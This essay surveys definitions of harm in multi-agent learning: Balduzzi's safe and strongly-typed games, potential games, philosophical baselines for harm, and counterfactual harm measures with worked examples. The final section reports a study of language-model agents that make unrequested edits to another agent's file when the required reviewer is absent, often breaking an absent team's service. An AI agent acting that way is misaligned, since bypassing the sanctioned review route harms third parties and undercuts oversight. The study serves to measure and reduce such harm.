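Checking every joint action is impossible, so a useful definition needs a test that works on the formulas for the losses. Balduzzi starts with *bilinear* games, in which agent 1 chooses a list **v**, agent 2 chooses a list **w**, and their losses are **v**ᵀA**w** and **v**ᵀB**w** for two tables of numbers A and B. (The raised T turns a list or table on its side so that the multiplication works.) The inner product is **w**ᵀAᵀB**w** for agent 1's step and **v**ᵀBAᵀ**v** for agent 2's. If the agents may choose any lists, the game is safe exactly when neither expression can be negative, which means that AᵀB and BAᵀ are *positive semidefinite*. If each agent controls one number, the condition is just that A and B do not have opposite signs.

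With longer lists, a change of coordinates can sometimes separate the game into independent parts. Suppose the same rotations of **v** and **w** turn both A and B into tables with zeros off the diagonal. Each pair of matching diagonal entries then describes a small game between one of agent 1's numbers and one of agent 2's. If the two entries in a pair never have opposite signs, every small game is safe, and so is the whole game. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If A is [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and B is [[1, 1], [−1, 1]], no such rotations exist, but the game is still safe because both inner products are sums of squares.

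*Strongly-typed* games extend this idea to losses of any smooth form. The definition has three parts. The first is *simultaneous factorisation*, which requires that all losses depend on the same intermediate quantities, or factors:

ℓₙ(**w**) = gₙ(z₁, …, z_L) for every agent n.

Each factor z is computed from its own set of directions in the space of joint actions, at right angles to every other factor's directions. The second part is *monotonic covariation*, which requires that if a rise in a factor increases one agent's loss, it does not decrease any other agent's loss. The third part requires the projections onto each factor's directions to *commute* with the projections onto the numbers each agent controls, so that applying them in either order gives the same result.

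Theorem 2 states that strongly-typed games are safe. Because the projections commute, there is one set of coordinates in which each coordinate belongs to a single factor and each agent controls some of the coordinates completely and the rest not at all. The inner product for agent m's step is then a sum over the coordinates that agent m controls. For coordinate i, which feeds factor z, the contribution is

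(slope of gₘ in z) × (slope of gₙ in z) × (slope of z in i)².

Under monotonic covariation, the product of the first two slopes is never negative, and the last term is a square, so every contribution is zero or positive.

A quadratic example shows what each part does. Let

ℓ₁ = (x + y)² + 3(x − y)²

ℓ₂ = 4(x + y)² + (x − y)².

The factors are (x + y)² and (x − y)², which vary along perpendicular directions, and both losses increase with each factor. In the open game, where each agent can change x and y, the inner product of the gradients is 32(x + y)² + 24(x − y)², which is never negative, so the game is safe. If agent 1 controls only x, the game is not safe. At (0, 1), the slopes in x are −4 for agent 1's loss and 6 for agent 2's, and their product is −24. The projections no longer commute, because agent 1 cannot lower one factor by changing x alone without also changing the other.

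### What the type system can check

The term "strong typing" comes from programming languages, where a type system labels the pieces of a program, for instance as numbers or text. The type system rules out *untrapped errors*, which go unnoticed when they happen and cause arbitrary behaviour later. It rejects every program that might contain such an error, so it also rejects some that would have worked. Strong typing in games likewise excludes some games that would have been safe. Balduzzi summarises the principle as "like should interact with like", where the types are the groups of directions behind the factors.

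The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a type checker can read the labels from the program's text, whereas strong typing only requires that suitable factors exist. Standard matrix methods can find the factors for quadratic and bilinear losses. Balduzzi called the definition a first and far from final attempt and left extracting nonlinear factors to future work, so a developer with several deep networks has no general procedure for finding them.

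Strong typing has the same trouble with mixed strategies as the basic definition. The bilinear test correctly rejects the altered matching pennies, because it covers all lists and not only probabilities, and setting **w** = (1, −1) gives −8. But play can still circle in other games that pass the test. One example, constructed for this purpose, is A = [[5, −2], [2, −1]] and B = [[1, 2], [−2, −5]]. AᵀB and BAᵀ are both [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so the inner products are sums of squares and the game is strongly typed. If the lists are probabilities, agent 1's slope in p is 4q − 1 and agent 2's slope in q is 3 − 4p, so play that starts close enough to the equilibrium p = ¾, q = ¼ circles it forever.

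One of Balduzzi's own applications has a similar flaw. It searches each of several sets of recordings for the direction along which the data vary most, where a direction is a list of numbers whose squares must add up to 1. Suppose one data set has variances of 2 and 1 along two axes, the other has variances of 1 and 2, and both searches adjust the same list (a, b). The variation captured is 1 + a² in the first data set and 2 − a² in the second. The total is always 3, so one search gains exactly what the other loses. Strong typing still classifies the problem as safe, because following either gradient would increase a² + b², which the rules forbid.

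Theorem 2 is correct about the inner products it describes. Before applying it to agents that face constraints, a developer has to rewrite the losses in terms of numbers that can vary freely, such as p and q.

### Potential games

Learning also settles down in *potential games*, a better-known class. A potential game has a single function, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's loss whenever that agent alone changes its action. (In a weighted potential game, the two changes need only be proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each agent.) Gradient flow in a potential game is gradient descent on the potential, so it cannot cycle.

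A potential does not determine how an agent's move affects the other agents. In Balduzzi's example, agent 1 controls x and has loss xy, while agent 2 controls y and has loss xy − 9x. The function xy is a potential because the extra term −9x does not depend on agent 2's choice. But the inner product of the two losses' gradients with respect to x is y(y − 9), which is negative for y between 0 and 9. At y = 1, lowering x reduces agent 1's loss and raises agent 2's loss by eight times as much.

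Sandholm writes each agent's payoff in a potential game as a term common to all agents plus a term that depends only on what the others do. The second term, here −9x, doesn't affect how the agent learns, but it can make other agents' learning harmful to that agent. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* describes potential games as having "aligned incentives". This is true of what the agents try to do, but their actions can still harm each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma, which is also a potential game.

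A designer who can cancel the second term, for instance by compensating agent 2 for changes in x, can make a potential game safe, because all the agents then have the same loss. The game's equilibria and learning paths stay the same. Candogan and colleagues change such terms for a different purpose. They show that doing so can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those that allow no further Pareto improvement.

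Compensation of this kind cannot make matching pennies safe. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) restates a result by Candogan and colleagues that the payoffs of any finite game split uniquely into a potential part, a harmonic part and a part that no agent can influence through its own choice. Matching pennies is a harmonic game. The compensation only adds terms outside an agent's control, so the harmonic part stays the same and the agents' strategies keep cycling.

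Conversely, a strongly-typed game need not be a potential game. In Balduzzi's example, agent 1 controls x₁ and x₂ and has loss x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂, while agent 2 controls y₁ and y₂ and has loss 3x₁y₁ + 4x₂y₂. Agent 1's step has an inner product of 3y₁² + 8y₂² with agent 2's gradient, and the reverse inner product is also a sum of squares, so the game is safe. It is not a weighted potential game, because the ratio between the agents' weights would have to be 3 for the x₁y₁ terms and 2 for the x₂y₂ terms.

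### How many games are safe

A game is safe if all agents have the same loss, or positive multiples of it, because every inner product is then a positive multiple of a squared length and so cannot be negative. A game is also safe if no agent affects any other. But if two agents' losses always add up to a constant, their gradients along feasible directions are exact opposites, so any step that helps one agent harms the other.

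Most games lie in between, and few of them pass. Suppose two agents have two choices each, and their loss tables contain eight independent random numbers from one continuous distribution. Measured along feasible directions, the game is safe with probability exactly 1/36. (This calculation and the argument in the next paragraph are not Balduzzi's.) Barring exact coincidences, a slope that changes sign at some probability would conflict with the other agent's slope nearby. The losses in both tables must therefore fall steadily towards the same corner, which holds the lowest number in each table, while the opposite corner holds the highest. For a given corner, 2 of the 24 possible orderings of four numbers meet this condition, so the chance that both tables meet it is (1/12)², and multiplying by the four corners gives 1/36. In such a game, each agent has one choice that is better for both agents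 whatever the other does, so there is little conflict for a safety criterion to resolve.

The condition is just as strict for tasks that share a network. Suppose two tasks have smooth losses that curve upward in every direction, with minima at different weights. At the second task's minimum, the first task's loss still has a nonzero gradient. Near that minimum, the second task's gradient takes every direction, including the one opposite to the first task's gradient, so some steps there are unsafe. Such tasks can be safe everywhere only if the same weights minimize both losses. Balduzzi's result for open quadratic games includes this requirement, since its conditions give all the losses a common centre.

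Adding a player can also make a safe game unsafe, even if that player does nothing. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that any game becomes zero-sum if you add a player whose loss is minus the sum of everyone else's. A safe game with this extra player becomes unsafe as soon as anyone learns anything, because every improvement for the original players raises the new player's loss.

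## Harmed compared with what

In a safe game, no agent's loss rises as the agents learn, and Balduzzi equates this with nobody being harmed. But people don't always judge harm by whether someone is worse off than before. A medicine that slows a fatal disease may leave a patient sicker next month than today, yet few would say it harmed the patient.

### Three baselines

Judging whether an act harmed someone requires a baseline payoff. The act harmed them only if it left them with a payoff u below that baseline.

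The *historical* baseline is the person's payoff just before the act. *Harm* (Rabenberg, 2015) defines the historical view as the claim that someone is harmed when some component of their well-being declines.

The *counterfactual* baseline is the payoff the person would have had if the act had not occurred. Philosophers call the view that uses this baseline the counterfactual comparative account. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) defends a version in which an event is harmful overall for someone if they are better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than they are as a result of it. That world is the imagined situation without the event that otherwise differs as little as possible from the real one.

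The *default* baseline is a level that the person was due, such as the service a contract promises. (Research on safe Pareto improvements uses another kind of default, the way that delegates would have acted under their original instructions.)

The three can give different amounts of harm for the same step. In the computer-sharing game, when both agents take their first step from (1, 1) at once, agent 1's loss rises from 3 to 3.04. The table shows how much harm agent 2's step did to agent 1 under each of the three. The last row applies if agent 1's owner had paid for a loss of at most 3.5.

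| Baseline | Agent 1's loss at the baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: before the steps | 3 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual: agent 2 stays still | 2.64 | 0.40 |
| Default: the level paid for | 3.5 | none |

The historical figure is small because agent 1's own step offset most of the damage. Balduzzi's inner product gives 0.4, the counterfactual figure. For a single step, then, his definition is counterfactual. It compares an agent taking a step with that agent not taking it, while every other agent stays where it is. If only one agent moves, the situation before the step is the same as the situation without it, so the historical and counterfactual baselines coincide.

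A default level is not enough by itself to define harm, because whether someone has come to harm depends partly on how they got into their present state. Rabenberg considers a view that sets an acceptability threshold for each component of well-being and counts anyone below a threshold as harmed. He argues that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is harmed but stays far above any threshold. Conversely, a magician who replaces someone's torn-off arm with a mediocre one does no harm, even though the new arm is still below the acceptable level.

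### Harmless steps that lead to a worse result

Over a whole run of learning, the historical and counterfactual baselines can come far apart, even in a safe game. The following example is constructed to show this and does not come from the literature. Agent 1 controls x and agent 2 controls y, each between 0 and 1, and both receive the same payoff:

10(1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y).

The agents do best by choosing opposite extremes. The pair x = 0, y = 1 is worth 10 to each agent, x = 1, y = 0 is worth 4, and matching extremes are worth 0. Because both agents receive the same payoff, the game is safe.

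Let the agents start at x = 0.45, y = 0.

| Who learns | Final x | Final y | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.45 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Agent 2 only | 0.45 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Agent 1 only | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Both, at the same rate | 1 | 0 | 4 |

At the start, the payoff rises by 4 per unit of x and 3.7 per unit of y, so agent 1 raises x and agent 2 raises y. The slope in y is 10 − 14x, which turns negative once x passes 5/7. By then y has reached only about 0.18, and agent 2 lowers it back to 0.

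The shared payoff never falls. Agent 2 ends 2.2 better off than it began, but 1.5 worse off than if agent 1 had not learned. Balduzzi's test does not detect this loss because it evaluates each step from the joint action that the earlier steps produced. When agent 2 reverses course and lowers y, that is its best move given agent 1's current action. The comparison at each step is counterfactual, but together the steps guarantee only that no agent ends worse off than it started, which is a historical comparison.

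The counterfactual baseline for a run also needs a precise description of what agent 1 would have done instead. Suppose agent 1 had waited until y reached 0.03 and then learned as usual. Both agents would have ended at x = 0, y = 1 with a payoff of 10. The outcome depends on whether x − y is above or below 3/7 when both begin to learn. Agent 1's learning lowered agent 2's payoff by 1.5 compared with never learning, and by 6 compared with learning slightly later.

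Agent 1's learning can leave agent 2 worse off than if agent 1 had kept its strategy fixed, because each agent's best choice depends on what the other does. In the few random two-by-two games that pass the safety test, neither agent's best choice depends on the other's, so this harm cannot occur.

A developer who trains all the agents can measure run-level harm directly by repeating the run with one agent frozen and comparing the others' final losses with those from the original run. This takes one extra run per agent. This measurement is rarely possible when the agents belong to different companies and have already interacted in a market.

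### Omission and preemption

The run-level comparison is closer to what most philosophers mean by harm, but the counterfactual account has its own well-known problems. Hanna answers two objections that the philosopher Ben Bradley raised in 2012.

One problem concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley found this implausible, because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

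Hanna accepts this implication and defends it. If the Joker harmed Robin, he did so only by changing Batman's mind about giving Robin a gift. That change of mind left Robin without the gift, so it must have harmed him too, though only slightly. Hanna adds that the account does not count every failure to give a benefit as a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one where the idea never occurred to him, and Robin gets no car there either.

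The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that losing an unpromised gift is no harm, and so denies that even the Joker harmed Robin. Hanna allows for this view by suggesting that the account could ignore losses below a certain size. Batman would then not harm Robin by withholding golf clubs, but he would by withholding a large sum of money.

Balduzzi's definition avoids the problem because an agent that stays still always passes. But it also allows omissions that most people would count as harmful. For example, an agent whose job is to release computing time every night could keep it all without ever taking a step that the definition counts as unsafe.

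Bradley's other objection concerns *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that another cause would otherwise have produced. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would still have died without the heart attack, so on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him.

Hanna replies, following the philosopher Justin Klocksiem, that the heart attack was harmful in one respect but not overall. It belonged to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future, which explains why it seems harmful. But if he had known the cannonball was coming, he would have had little reason to care which one killed him, as long as the heart attack was no more painful.

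Rabenberg thinks preemption refutes the account. In his example, Jim breaks someone's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at that moment. Jim's act leaves the victim no worse off in any respect than they would otherwise have been, yet Rabenberg finds it absurd to deny that the break was a harm. He also examines a repair by Judith Thomson, who compares the victim's state with any better state that the act prevented, including having the healthy arm that Jim broke. This makes Jim's act a harm, but Rabenberg points out that removal from a healthy state is a historical notion. The repair also counts some pure benefits as harms. A doctor who gives a dying patient the better of two pills would be harming them if the other pill was superior in some trivial respect.

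A harder case for Hanna is one where the same person would have done something worse. A man named Knight, enraged by a philosopher, chokes him. Without anger management, Knight would have dismembered him. The counterfactual account counts the choking as a benefit. Hanna agrees if Knight could not control himself. If Knight acted freely, Hanna uses a different baseline, on which a free act harms someone overall if they would have been better off had the agent not freely performed an act of that type. The agent's most basic intention, here to hurt the victim, determines the type of act.

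This case can arise in software, where an agent that would otherwise delete a neighbour's jobs could pass the plain counterfactual test by only slowing them down. Hanna's repair classifies an act by its intention, and a gradient step has none. Balduzzi's test needs no such classification. It compares every step with staying still, so a harmful step fails even if the agent would otherwise have done something worse. The test also handles preemption by others. If agent 1 takes computing time that agent 3 was about to take, agent 1's step still fails, because the test holds agent 3 still.

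Bradley himself drew a more radical conclusion, calling the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposing to replace it with better-behaved notions (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*). Beckers and colleagues reply that lawmakers already rely on it, since the draft of the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. They add that people can get by with an informal sense of harm, but automated systems need a definition. Balduzzi's definition is arguably the kind of replacement Bradley wanted. An increase in loss from a single step is precise and computable, and it leaves aside much of what makes harm hard to define, including whether a loss was legitimate.

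### Counterfactual harm as a quantity

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a number that an algorithm can use. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, and the outcome is y. Let ā be a default action, and let U measure how well off the user is. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

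The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened. The maximum keeps only the cases in which the user would have done better under the default. The benefit b has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities account for the whole difference in expected utility:

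E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x].

Any difference in utility is its positive part, the benefit, minus its negative part, the harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between an action that brings some benefit without harm and one that increases both by the same amount.

The main example is a disease that half of all patients survive untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

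| | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (the default) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it. Half of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, which gives the harm of 0.1.

That figure depends on the assumption that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, the harm would be 0, and if only those who were going to survive had it, the harm would be 0.2. The survival rates would be 50% and 80% in every case. Calculating the harm therefore requires a causal model of why patients recover, not just the survival rates from a trial.

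The example also shows that an update that is harmless by Balduzzi's definition, because it harms no agent, may still harm some of the people an agent serves. If an agent's loss is the death rate among its patients, either treatment lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, so an update that moves the patients from no treatment to treatment 2 looks harmless. Most training losses are averages of this kind.

Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting λh from its utility, where h is the harm and a larger λ means greater aversion to it. They tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials. With λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose slightly below the usual optimum cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%.

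This differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another example, an assistant manages an investment for a user, Alice. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. It treats the market's swings as its own doing. An assistant that penalises harm strongly enough makes the trade, because Alice is never worse off than she would have been if it had left her investment alone.

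Richens and colleagues prove that adjusting an ordinary reward cannot, in general, produce the same behaviour. For any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, even if the agent retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another one offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. The proof assumes that the user's utility depends to some degree on outcomes.

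The definition of harm leaves the choice of default action to whoever applies it. A bystander who does not treat a dying patient does no harm compared with a default of no treatment. A doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 does harm by withholding it, because the default is then treatment 1. The choice of default also determines how much harm agent 1 does in the case of the two learners. If its default is to stay put, its learning causes a harm of 1.5. If its default is ordinary gradient descent, the harm is zero by construction, because the agent did exactly what was expected.

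### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues set a default utility d, a level of well-being, and combine it with a formal definition of causation. An act rather than an alternative causes one outcome rather than another under three conditions:

- **AC1.** The act and the outcome both happened.
- **AC2.** Switching to the alternative would have produced the other outcome, possibly with some further facts held fixed as they actually were.
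- **AC3.** The act contains no superfluous parts.

The act harms someone if it also meets the first two of the following conditions, and it *strictly* harms them if it meets all three:

- **H1.** The utility of the actual outcome is below d.
- **H2.** The act rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3.** The outcome that would really have followed from that alternative, with nothing held fixed, is no worse than the actual one.

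AC2 deals with preemption. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if that fact stays fixed, he survives without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is being alive. H1 deals with omissions. Robin had no claim to golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and he does not fall below it. If he were a caddy whose employer had given him clubs every season, his default would be higher, and the employer would harm him by keeping the clubs. Similarly, getting no tip harms an American waiter but may not harm a European one.

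H3 matters when an act prevents something worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary vehicle, and its driver, Bob, suffers a minor injury. The injury has a utility of 0.5, the collision would have had a utility of 0, and the default, being unhurt, has a utility of 1. If we hold fixed that there was no collision, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. But if we don't hold that fixed, he would have hit the other vehicle, so the harm was not strict and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified. Bob may answer that the car could have warned him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

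The two groups criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never be harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, they argue, the doctor has harmed the patient. But following the guidelines is the obvious default, so the treatment would not count as harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and does not imply moral approval, so a modeller can compare the drug with no treatment instead. This resolves the example, but it confirms how much the judgement of harm depends on the modeller's choice of default.

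Another dispute concerns preemption. When Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before Eve would have, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's behaviour fixed and count only Alice's direct effect on Bob. But when Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, they count the total effect, which includes the torture she prevented. They concede that this case has the same causal structure as a theft that prevents a larger theft, where they count only the direct effect. Beckers and colleagues object that being able to choose which effect to count lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues regard direct and total harm as answers to different questions, and say that people use the word "harm" in asking both.

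Richens and colleagues also offer counterexamples to the causal definition. In one, an officer leaves a drowning soldier in a river, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. AC2 allows us to hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not shoot, so the officer counts as having harmed a man he could not have saved. In another case, Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague gives Bob the same amount. Bob is back at his natural default level, so H1 fails and the definition counts the theft as harmless.

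Both definitions leave the crucial choice to judgment, and the counterexamples mostly show what happens when someone makes that choice badly or cannot make it freely enough. Balduzzi's test fixes everything in advance by making staying still the default action and assuming that the other agents do not react. Each agent's step has to pass separately, so Alice's theft fails even if a colleague repays Bob. But the test cannot account for obligations to act or for effects that arise through other agents' later learning.

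### Counterfactual harm in systems that learn

Recent work has had to address the problem that nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much harm an AI system's internal model of the world predicts its decisions will do, compared with a baseline decision. They conclude that an outside observer can use the system's behaviour to narrow down the answer but cannot generally determine it exactly. This is because two systems choosing between the two treatments could have models with identical survival rates, and make the same choices, but differ on whether the patients who died would otherwise have lived.

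*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) adds a harm penalty to reinforcement learning from recorded data. The paper defines an action's harm rate as the probability that it gives an individual a worse outcome than a reference action would have. Its algorithm estimates this rate for every recorded decision, subtracts β times the rate from the outcome, and then applies fitted Q-iteration to the adjusted data. Fitted Q-iteration is a standard method that repeatedly estimates the long-run value of each action.

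Because no patient receives both treatments at once, the records can't show how the two outcomes are related within one person. Li and colleagues assume a correlation between the outcomes and repeat the analysis with different values for it. They also assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and its result.

In simulations with 1,000 individuals and 20 decisions each, the method did the least harm of the four policies compared and achieved the second-best outcome. Li and colleagues then used a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 monthly records each. The algorithm chose among four drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. These are the results with an assumed correlation of zero:

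| Policy | Estimated outcome | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments in the records | 3.345 | 0.383 |
| Random choice | 3.360 | 0.339 |
| Trained on outcomes alone | 6.063 | 0.268 |
| Harm penalty, β = 3 | 5.324 | 0.122 |
| Harm penalty, β = 5 | 5.112 | 0.081 |
| Harm penalty, β = 7 | 5.095 | 0.065 |

Across all the penalties and correlations tried, the harm rate was 51% to 76% lower than with training on outcomes alone, and the outcome was 6% to 19% lower. These figures are estimates from a model, and nobody observed the harms. The harm rate listed for the policy trained on outcomes alone is 0.268 under every assumed correlation, even though the formula for the rate depends on the correlation. The results are therefore of little use for judging how much that assumption matters.

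Like Balduzzi's test, the algorithm measures harm one step at a time. Each month, it compares the chosen drug with the reference drug from the patient's current state and counts only that month's outcome. A drug that beats the reference this month but leaves the patient with worse options next month does not count as harmful. The estimates of long-run value discourage such a choice when it is bad for patients on average, but the harm penalty does not protect the individual patient whom that choice leaves worse off.

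## Where ordinary judgments of harm differ from increased loss

Even with a baseline for comparison, people may disagree about whether a worse result is a harm. Balduzzi offered his principle as common sense, but ordinary judgments of harm differ from his measure, increased loss. People accept many increases in loss without complaint, and they object to many harms that don't increase any agent's loss.

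### Losing to a competitor

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. He did not think this justified protecting people from competition. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill held that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared this, because people in general are better off when nobody is deterred from pursuing their goals by such effects on others. He thought society should step in only when someone succeeds through fraud, treachery or force.

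Lawyers call a loss of this kind *damnum absque injuria*, Latin for "loss without injury". If someone opens a burger stand near yours and takes half your customers, you cannot sue, because they have violated none of your rights. Traditionally, you also had no remedy against a neighbour whose tall building blocked your light. Such losses occur in private life too. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* mentions that when a lover falls out of love, the setback can be life-changing.

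All of these would count as harm under Balduzzi's definition, and some philosophers would agree. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, calls lost customers a prime example of "unobjectionable harming" and quotes the legal philosophers Arthur Ripstein and Ronald Dworkin, who both treat competitive losses as harms that wrong nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg used "harm" more narrowly, only for setbacks to someone's interests that result from another person's wrongful act or omission. The burger stand does nothing wrongful, so it harms no one in this sense.

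Both usages are coherent, but "do no harm" is a common-sense principle only when harm is understood narrowly. Hardly anyone accepts the principle if harm includes every competitive loss. Dworkin thought that nobody could even begin to lead a life if such harms were banned. Balduzzi's principle is appealing because of the narrow sense, but his formula measures harm in the wide sense.

The formula also does not account for how a loss came about. Cornell quotes an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which a new petrol station draws revenue away from the one opposite. The new station's owner could have achieved the same result by destroying the rival's pumps. If the rival loses the same amount of money either way, Balduzzi's test treats the two acts alike.

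Adding a list of rights to the definition would not be enough. In a Florida case that Cornell discusses, Azar followed his former employer's customers and persuaded them to cancel their property purchases and buy from him. The customers were legally free to cancel within three days, so the employer had no right to keep them, but the court still found against Azar. Cornell concludes that competitors can wrong each other without violating anyone's rights.

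A designer could instead give each agent a second function that rises only when the agent suffers a harm, and test other agents' steps against that function. This would bring the verdicts closer to ordinary judgment, but agents' ordinary losses could then rise, and Balduzzi's convergence proof depends on those losses not rising.

A better defence of the original definition is to read it as a judgment on the rules of a game, not on the players. Mill noted that opposed interests often arise from bad social institutions. Hussain argues that institutions can mistreat people by "pitting" them against each other, so that one person can secure an important good only by interfering with someone else's plan to secure one. In the populations of neural networks that Balduzzi had in mind, no network has a right to win, and a conflict between two tasks is a fault in the design. The defence is less convincing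 for markets, where conflict between sellers benefits buyers.

### Two sellers and their buyers

Suppose two sellers offer similar products. (This example is not from the literature.) A seller who charges p while its rival charges r sells 12 − 2p + r units. Production costs nothing, so the seller earns

p(12 − 2p + r).

If both charge the same price, each earns p(12 − p), which is highest at the collusive price of 6, where each earns 36. Sellers that learn separately don't stay at this price. As a seller raises its own price, its earnings change at the rate 12 − 4p + r. This rate is −6 when both prices are 6, so gradient descent on the seller's loss cuts its price. The rival's earnings fall by 6 for each unit of the cut. The inner product is −36, so the step is unsafe. For example, a cut from 6 to 5 raises the cutter's earnings to 40 and lowers the rival's to 30.

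At a price of 3, each seller earns 27, and the same formula gives a slope of +3. Each seller therefore raises its price, which helps the rival, and the inner product is 9. This step is safe because if one seller raises its price to 4, it earns 28 and the rival earns 30.

At any positive prices, a seller gains when its rival charges more, so every price rise that follows a seller's gradient is safe and every price cut that does so is unsafe. Sellers that start at a price of 3 reach the Nash equilibrium at 4 through safe rises, while sellers that start at 6 reach it through unsafe cuts.

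| Price charged by both | Units each sells | Each seller earns | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (collusive) | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 4 (Nash equilibrium) | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |

The last column gives the buyers' surplus, which is the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay. The sellers' game leaves this out because the buyers are not players. Suppose a third player represents the buyers, controls neither price and has a loss equal to minus their surplus. As long as both sellers charge a positive price and make sales, any price rise harms the buyers and any cut harms the rival, so no price change is safe. A seller passes the test only where its gradient is zero and it leaves its price unchanged, as at the equilibrium.

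People ordinarily approve of price cuts and condemn agreements to keep prices high. Mill's explanation, in his defence of free trade, was that goods are cheapest and best when sellers are free and buyers are equally free to go elsewhere. Balduzzi's definition cannot reproduce this judgment. It counts price cuts that undo collusion as harmful when buyers are left out, and any price change as harmful when they are included. Approving the cut requires weighing the buyers' gain against the rival's loss, which the definition is designed to avoid.

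### Accepted risks and sacrifices

Consent also affects whether people call something a harm. Mill argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if it is certain to collapse and there is no time to warn him. If there is only a danger of collapse, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk.

Balduzzi's test gives sensible results for some risks. Suppose another agent's step gives agent 2 a sure gain of 1 and a 10% chance of losing 5. If agent 2's loss is an average over outcomes, it falls by 0.5, and the step is safe even when it turns out badly. If the chance is 30% instead, the average loss rises by 0.5 and the step is unsafe, whether or not agent 2 agreed to it. One might reply that an agent that cares only about its average loss would never agree to the second gamble.

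That reply doesn't cover bargains. Agent 2 might accept slower service today in return for priority tomorrow, and both agents might gain overall. But agent 1's use of extra computing time today still fails the test, because the test applies to each step separately. *Worse Together* came closer to ordinary judgment by counting only interference without consent.

The test also treats sacrifice as unsafe. Balduzzi's inequality includes the moving agent's own loss, so an agent that raises its own loss at all to help another fails the test, though agents that follow their own gradients never do this. Mill, by contrast, held that people are not accountable to society for conduct that affects only themselves.

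### Harm to those outside the game

Like the buyers, many people and organisations are affected by a system without taking part in it. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied this with language-model agents. Two copies of a model had separate tasks in a small shared code repository, and one needed a change to a file that the other owned. Their instructions were to send such requests to a reviewer, who was unavailable for most of the tasks. The owner could still edit the file as a favour, although nobody had told it to help and it earned nothing for helping.

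On some tasks, called traps, the obvious edit broke a service belonging to an absent team. Every trap also had a safe solution. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass. Across four models, 43.7% of favours on trap tasks were harmful. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ranged from 25% to 75.2% for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models.

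The researchers then tried to make the GPT agents' help safer, with 200 trap tasks in each condition. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of tasks on which the owner did a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the other agent's success rate fell by the same amount. Automatic error reports after each task reduced harm about as much, and favours became more common. The counts below are calculated from the study's percentages.

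| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report listing the edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 |
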